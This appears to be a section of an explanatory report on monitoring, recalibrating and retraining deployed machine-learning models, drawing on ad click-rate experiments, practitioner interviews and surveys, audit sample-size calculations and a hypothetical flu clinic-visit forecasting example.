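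With six hours of data, rescaling made calibration worse in 14 to 17 of 48 cases, depending on the random seed used to train the models. In the worst case, a model's predicted click rate was 0.7 percentage points too low in the evening but 0.3 points too high the next day. The correction raised predictions that were already too high, and the calibration error roughly doubled from 0.54 to 1.12 points.

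A longer period helped, up to a point. The next table leaves out the first test day of each round, which leaves 36 cases.

| Data used for rescaling | Cases in which calibration got worse |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 15–18 |
| 6 hours | 13–17 |
| 12 hours | 3–5 |
| 24 hours | 9–11 |

A random sample of about 93,000 ad showings from the 12-hour period gave 88 percent of the benefit of using all 1.9 million, while a similar number from a single hour gave almost none, so the number of showings was not the main reason for the difference. A single hour may represent the next day poorly, even if many people click during it. But Liu could not separate the age of the data from the time of day, so 12 hours may not be the best choice on another platform.

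Recalibrating with isotonic regression on twelve hours of data lowered the average calibration error from 0.76 to 0.43 points in the first round and from 0.90 to 0.58 in the second. It hardly changed AUC, as expected. Newer training data did not have the same effect. On both full test days that the two rounds shared, the simplest model, a logistic regression, was worse calibrated when trained on the window that started one day later.

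A 12-hour correction took one or two seconds to fit and apply, while training took 10 seconds for the simplest model and 10 to 12 minutes for the slowest. Rescaling instead of retraining therefore saves minutes for the slowest model but only seconds for the simplest. In a simulated auction, rescaling with six hours of data had little effect on profit, changing it by between −0.21 and +0.26 percent. Liu also tried rescaling only when calibration had recently been poor. This did no better than always using isotonic regression, because one day's calibration error only weakly predicted the next day's.

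### How far the results apply to online behaviour

Some of the findings are simple enough to apply to any system. A threshold within the normal range of errors will waste refits, and a delay longer than the interval between refits will block some of them. The size of the gains is much less likely to carry over, because the choice of policy makes less difference when a model has less accuracy to regain. In Dasari's artificial streams, drift made an unchanged model no better than guessing, and on network traffic its accuracy fell to 29 percent, whereas the oldest vaccine-tweet classifiers lost only about a fifth of their initial score at the start of the pandemic.

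Two of the datasets in Regol and colleagues' tests come from online platforms. One contains Yelp reviews that may be fake, and the other contains game critiques that may become top critiques. On both, the forecasting method's combined cost was less than 1 percent below that of ADWIN at its stricter setting. Even the best schedule in hindsight had a combined cost only 1 to 2 percent below ADWIN's, so a better policy could have reduced it very little, at least over the range of refit costs tested.

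Dasari's result for incremental updating depends on immediate labels, so it should apply best to clicks. It is less relevant to flu, purchases or hand-labelled posts.

All of these tests also replay a fixed record, so they leave out any effect of the predictions on behaviour. The ad data, for example, contain only clicks on ads that the system showed in 2014, not responses to the different ads that a refitted model might have chosen.

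## How operators monitor and recalibrate in practice

Operators of live models have to fit updates around staff time, late labels and computing budgets. They also get only one attempt, whereas researchers can replay archived data to try every update schedule without risk.

### What practitioners report

*Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) is based on 45- to 75-minute interviews with 18 engineers who ran machine-learning models. Three worked on ads or recommendations, and the others worked in fields such as finance, retail and self-driving cars.

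The teams retrained their models at intervals ranging from an hour to a few months, and none reported a scientific method for choosing the interval. One team's training took three to four hours, so it started a new run whenever the last one finished. Another retrained every day because a single daily job was simple to manage. Newer papers describe similar habits. V and Ji mention fixed schedules and fixed drift thresholds, and Dasari says most teams retrain nightly, when a dashboard alarm goes off, or when someone notices a problem.

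Many of the engineers had set alerts on every input and output, so false alarms were common. The engineer who worked on recommender systems said that about 90 percent of alerts needed no immediate action, and could remember only one critical alert in years. At an advertising company, new staff dreaded being on call, so two people shared each shift, one of them to learn. The company also used another model to filter the alerts.

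Missing or corrupted data worried the engineers more than gradual drift did. In one case, the value a system used to fill in missing inputs had become corrupted. Late labels were another common complaint. An engineer in finance got them at least two weeks late, if at all, and another team had spent two to three years building a process for labelling live data by hand.

Seven of the 18 said that frequent retraining handled gradual drift. But retraining a model does not update the steps that prepare its data. One team had sorted a numerical input into ranges, and those ranges became useless as the data changed. Another had to keep revising its text-processing code because the most common words kept changing.

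When a model broke, several teams switched to an older or simpler one. Many released new models in stages, and some first ran them in "shadow mode", in which a model makes live predictions that users don't see. Shadow mode can't fully test a recommender system, because users can't click on recommendations they never see. In a later version of the study, *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar, Garcia and Hellerstein (2024) wrote that they had expected deployed models to need less human supervision.

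Surveys reach more people but in less depth. Zimelewicz, Kalinowski and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring*, collected 188 complete responses from 25 countries in early 2022. Of those who answered the question, 71 percent said their organisation did not follow practices such as automated retraining. A third said fewer than 20 percent of deployed projects monitored their models at all.

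*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 practitioners. Of these, 77 percent monitored their systems, and 47 percent used automated methods. About 40 percent said that finding and fixing a problem took between three days and more than a week. The two surveys asked different questions of different volunteers, so they can't show whether monitoring became more common.

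Self-reports also miss problems that nobody noticed. In Naveed and colleagues' survey, about three quarters of the people who monitored their systems had encountered problems, compared with about half of those who didn't. People who don't look for problems find fewer of them, and people who have had problems may start to monitor, so the difference probably doesn't mean that monitoring causes failures.

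Similarly, the engineer whose team retrained daily said that its models never went stale. That may be true, but the team would have to keep an older model running to find out what the daily updates prevented. Interviews can show how teams choose a retraining interval, but not whether a different one would have worked better.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, drew on 87 papers and three workshops attended by about 200 outside experts. It focuses on generative AI but describes familiar problems. Ground truth is often late or missing, teams struggle to set baselines and alarm thresholds, and experts have not settled how often to monitor.

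### Designing a recalibration programme

Without a standard procedure, each team has to design its own. The following order works well because the later choices depend on the earlier ones:

1. Define exactly what the model predicts and which measurement counts as the truth. Note how late that measurement arrives and how much its publisher tends to revise it.
2. Choose a simple baseline to beat, such as repeating the last known value. A model that can't beat it is not worth maintaining.
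3. Keep a dated log of platform changes, outages and major news stories. Otherwise, nobody will be able to tell a new search suggestion from an epidemic until the ground truth arrives.
4. Have people label a random sample of recent cases at regular intervals, even if no alarm has gone off.
5. Choose the window and the update interval by replaying old data, using only the figures available at each point in time. If several intervals do about equally well, the longest is usually the cheapest and safest.
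6. Set alarm thresholds outside the normal range of errors, and name the person who responds. An alarm should start an investigation. It should lead to a refit only if there is enough new ground truth to learn from.
7. Decide how to check an update before release. Meta's three levels of checking, for example, are stricter for larger changes.
8. Keep the last good model ready to run, along with its data and processing code, and decide in advance what would justify going back to it.
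9. Decide before launch how long the model may do worse than the baseline before the team redesigns or retires it. In 2012–13, Google Flu Trends had more than four times the error of a naive forecast for a whole flu season.

*ChequeMark* (2026) proposes an update plan, not yet in use, for a model that detects fraudulent bank deposits. An alert goes off if a 30-day average of the model's performance falls more than 5 percent below the baseline, or if a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on an important input gives a p-value below 0.01. If the responsible people approve, the system retrains the model on 12 months of labelled data and tests it on held-out cases. A register records each version's training date, settings, results and status (shadow, production or retired), and every prediction carries a version number.

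The register is a good idea because it lets analysts trace any past prediction to the model that made it. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov trigger would probably cause many false alarms at a large bank, because the test flags even trivial changes in large samples.

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) presents a framework that chooses whether to respond to an alarm by retraining the model, alerting a person or returning to an earlier model.

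The law requires some operators to monitor their models. Article 72, in the EU AI Act's *Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance* chapter, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's lifetime, following a documented plan. It sets no retraining schedule. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance on the monitoring plan, including a template. A forecast of total clinic visits would probably not count as high-risk.

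### How many labels an audit needs

Suppose a classifier used to be right 85 percent of the time, and its operators want to know if accuracy has fallen to 80 percent. They accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed (a one-sided test), and want an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall if it has happened. The number of random labelled cases they need is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.85 × 0.15) + 0.842 × √(0.80 × 0.20)) ÷ (0.85 − 0.80)]² ≈ 342.

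The figures 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 percent chance of a false alarm and the 80 percent chance of detecting the drop. The square roots measure how much chance affects each case at the old and new accuracy. With 342 cases, the operators should expect about 51 errors if accuracy has not changed and 68 if it has fallen to 80 percent. They would raise an alarm at 63 or more errors.

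Larger changes take far fewer cases to detect, and a fall from 85 to 75 percent takes only 91. That figure applies when the old accuracy is known exactly. If the 85 percent is an estimate from a sample, the operator has to compare two samples, and detecting a fall to 80 percent takes about 713 cases in each.

A team that can label 50 cases a week needs seven weeks to collect 342. If accuracy falls halfway through, the cases from before the fall will make it look smaller than it is. Auditing more often produces more false alarms. If each audit has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, weekly audits would produce two or three a year, and quarterly audits about one every five years.

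Random samples are inefficient for rare outcomes. If 1 percent of posts mention a lost job, 342 random posts will contain three or four that do. Testing whether the classifier still finds 85 percent of such posts takes 342 of them, which requires a random sample of about 34,000 posts.

Targeted sampling reduces the number of posts the team must label. Suppose the classifier flags 1,200 of 100,000 posts as reporting a job loss. The team labels 400 of the flagged posts and finds that 280 do report one, which suggests about 840 of the 1,200 do. It also labels 1,000 of the 98,800 unflagged posts and finds 2 job-loss posts, which suggests the classifier missed about 198 in total. The classifier therefore finds an estimated 840 ÷ (840 + 198) = 81 percent of job-loss posts.

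This estimate is still uncertain because it depends on those two missed posts. It would have been 89 percent with one missed post and 68 percent with four. The team should therefore label more of the unflagged posts that scored just below the classifier's cut-off, where misses are most likely. It should also label a random sample of the other unflagged posts, because people may have started to describe losing a job in words that the classifier doesn't recognise. It should then weight each labelled post by one divided by its chance of selection.

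Small groups have the same problem. If 5 percent of users are over 70, a random sample of 342 includes about 17 of them. The team can instead draw 342 cases from that group, then weight them at 5 percent when it calculates overall accuracy.

### An example: forecasting clinic visits

A hypothetical health agency estimates every Monday how many people visited clinics with flu-like illness in the week just ended. It has complete search data by then, but the official counts arrive two weeks late. Its model resembles ARGO. It uses past counts and search volumes for 40 terms, and is fitted to a moving window of 104 weeks. When the team replayed old data, the model's estimates were typically off by 8 percent, compared with 12 percent for the counts-only model that serves as the baseline.

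Every week, the team checks the search data for missing values and sudden jumps in single terms. It also downloads some old data again to see if the provider has revised it, then publishes the new estimate. When an official count arrives, the team compares it with the estimate published two weeks earlier and with the counts-only model's estimate for the same week. A cumulative-sum test adds up the errors.

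The team refits the weights every four weeks. In the replay, weekly refits were hardly more accurate, much as in Zanotti's tests on retail sales. The team releases the new version only if its estimates for the past year are close to the old version's or someone can explain the difference.

Every quarter, medical staff recheck a random sample of 342 visits that clinics recorded as flu-like illness. Normally about 51 of them, or 15 percent, don't meet the definition. If 63 or more don't, the ground truth may have changed, as it did when COVID-19 patients entered the CDC's counts. In that case, refitting would train the model to predict the wrong target.

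Now suppose that the search engine starts suggesting ten of the 40 terms to its users. The team records the date, pauses scheduled refits and switches to a spare version of the model, fitted without those ten terms. It can also estimate the effect of the suggestions before any official counts arrive:

| | Week before | Week after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for the 30 other terms | 40,000 | 44,000 | +10% |
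| Searches for the 10 suggested terms | 20,000 | 33,000 | +65% |

If illness explains the 10 percent rise in the other terms, the suggested terms should have risen to 22,000 searches. Their actual volume is 1.5 times that, so the team divides the new volumes of the suggested terms by 1.5 and runs the corrected model in shadow mode. This correction assumes that illness affects both groups of terms equally and that the suggestions did not draw searches away from the other terms.

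Official counts for the first four weeks after the change are available six weeks after it. If weekly errors are independent and typically 8 percent, their average over four weeks is typically off by 4 percent, so the team can detect a remaining error of 20 percent but not one of 5 percent. If the corrected model passes, the team puts it into use and resumes refitting. Refitting without the correction would have achieved little by then, because only four of the 104 weeks in the window came after the change.

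A burst of news coverage needs a different response because its effect will probably fade. Suppose a famous singer goes to hospital with flu, and searches for "flu" triple in two days while searches for "child fever" barely change. The team again uses a version of the model without the affected terms, but it doesn't correct or refit anything. If the official counts later show no rise in visits, the team leaves those weeks out of future refits, because including them would give searches for "flu" too little weight in a normal winter.

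If visits did rise, some of the extra patients may have come because of the news coverage. Their visits still count because the agency forecasts visits rather than infections. If the agency's own forecast caused the coverage, the team also has to consider whether the forecast changed the number of visits.

### Hazards of frequent updating

Frequent updates give bad data more chances to enter a model. One example of bad data is the false report of nearly 300,000 unemployment claims in Connecticut. People could also flood a platform with posts to influence a forecast. A team can hold back unusual data until someone has checked them, limit how far a single update can move the estimates, and count users instead of posts. If bad data still get through, the team must both restore the previous model and remove the bad data from the window, or the next refit will use them again.

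Frequent updates can also reduce accuracy by correcting for random error. Suppose the clinic model is perfectly calibrated, with independent weekly errors of typically 8 percent. If the team rescales every estimate to cancel the latest known error, that week's random error is added to the new week's, and the typical error rises to √(8² + 8²) = 11.3 percent. Using the average of four weeks' errors gives 8.9 percent, and correcting for only half of that average gives 8.2 percent. Longer windows and partial corrections therefore add less error when the model is well calibrated, but they take longer to fix a real fault.

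Updates also make figures harder to compare over time. Suppose the agency publishes an estimate of 10,000 visits one week and, after an update, 9,300 the next. The published figures show a fall of 7 percent, but if the new model's estimate for the first week is 9,200, its estimates show a rise of about 1 percent. The agency should recalculate earlier weeks with each new version and publish the revised series, while keeping the original estimates available so that outsiders can judge how accurate they were at the time.

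The team can also keep a frozen reference model, which it runs every week but never updates. If the frozen model gets worse while the updated one stays accurate, the updates are probably working. If both get worse, the searches may no longer be related to illness, or the recent weeks may be harder to predict.

Finally, recent official figures can hide the failure of a platform signal. Suppose a model that uses searches and past counts has an average error of 5 percent in the 46 quiet weeks of the year and 12 percent in the six weeks when illness changes quickly. If searches then become useless, the past counts may keep the error at 5 percent in the quiet weeks, but the error in the other six rises to 25 percent. The average for the year rises only from 5.8 to 7.3 percent, even though the error has more than doubled in the weeks when people need the model most.

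Comparing the full model with a counts-only version shows how much the search data still improves the estimates. The team should make this comparison over at least one full flu season, because a quiet summer is a weak test of either model, and should assess weeks of rapid change separately. If the search data no longer improves the estimates in those weeks, the team should look for better inputs or publish the counts-only forecast.
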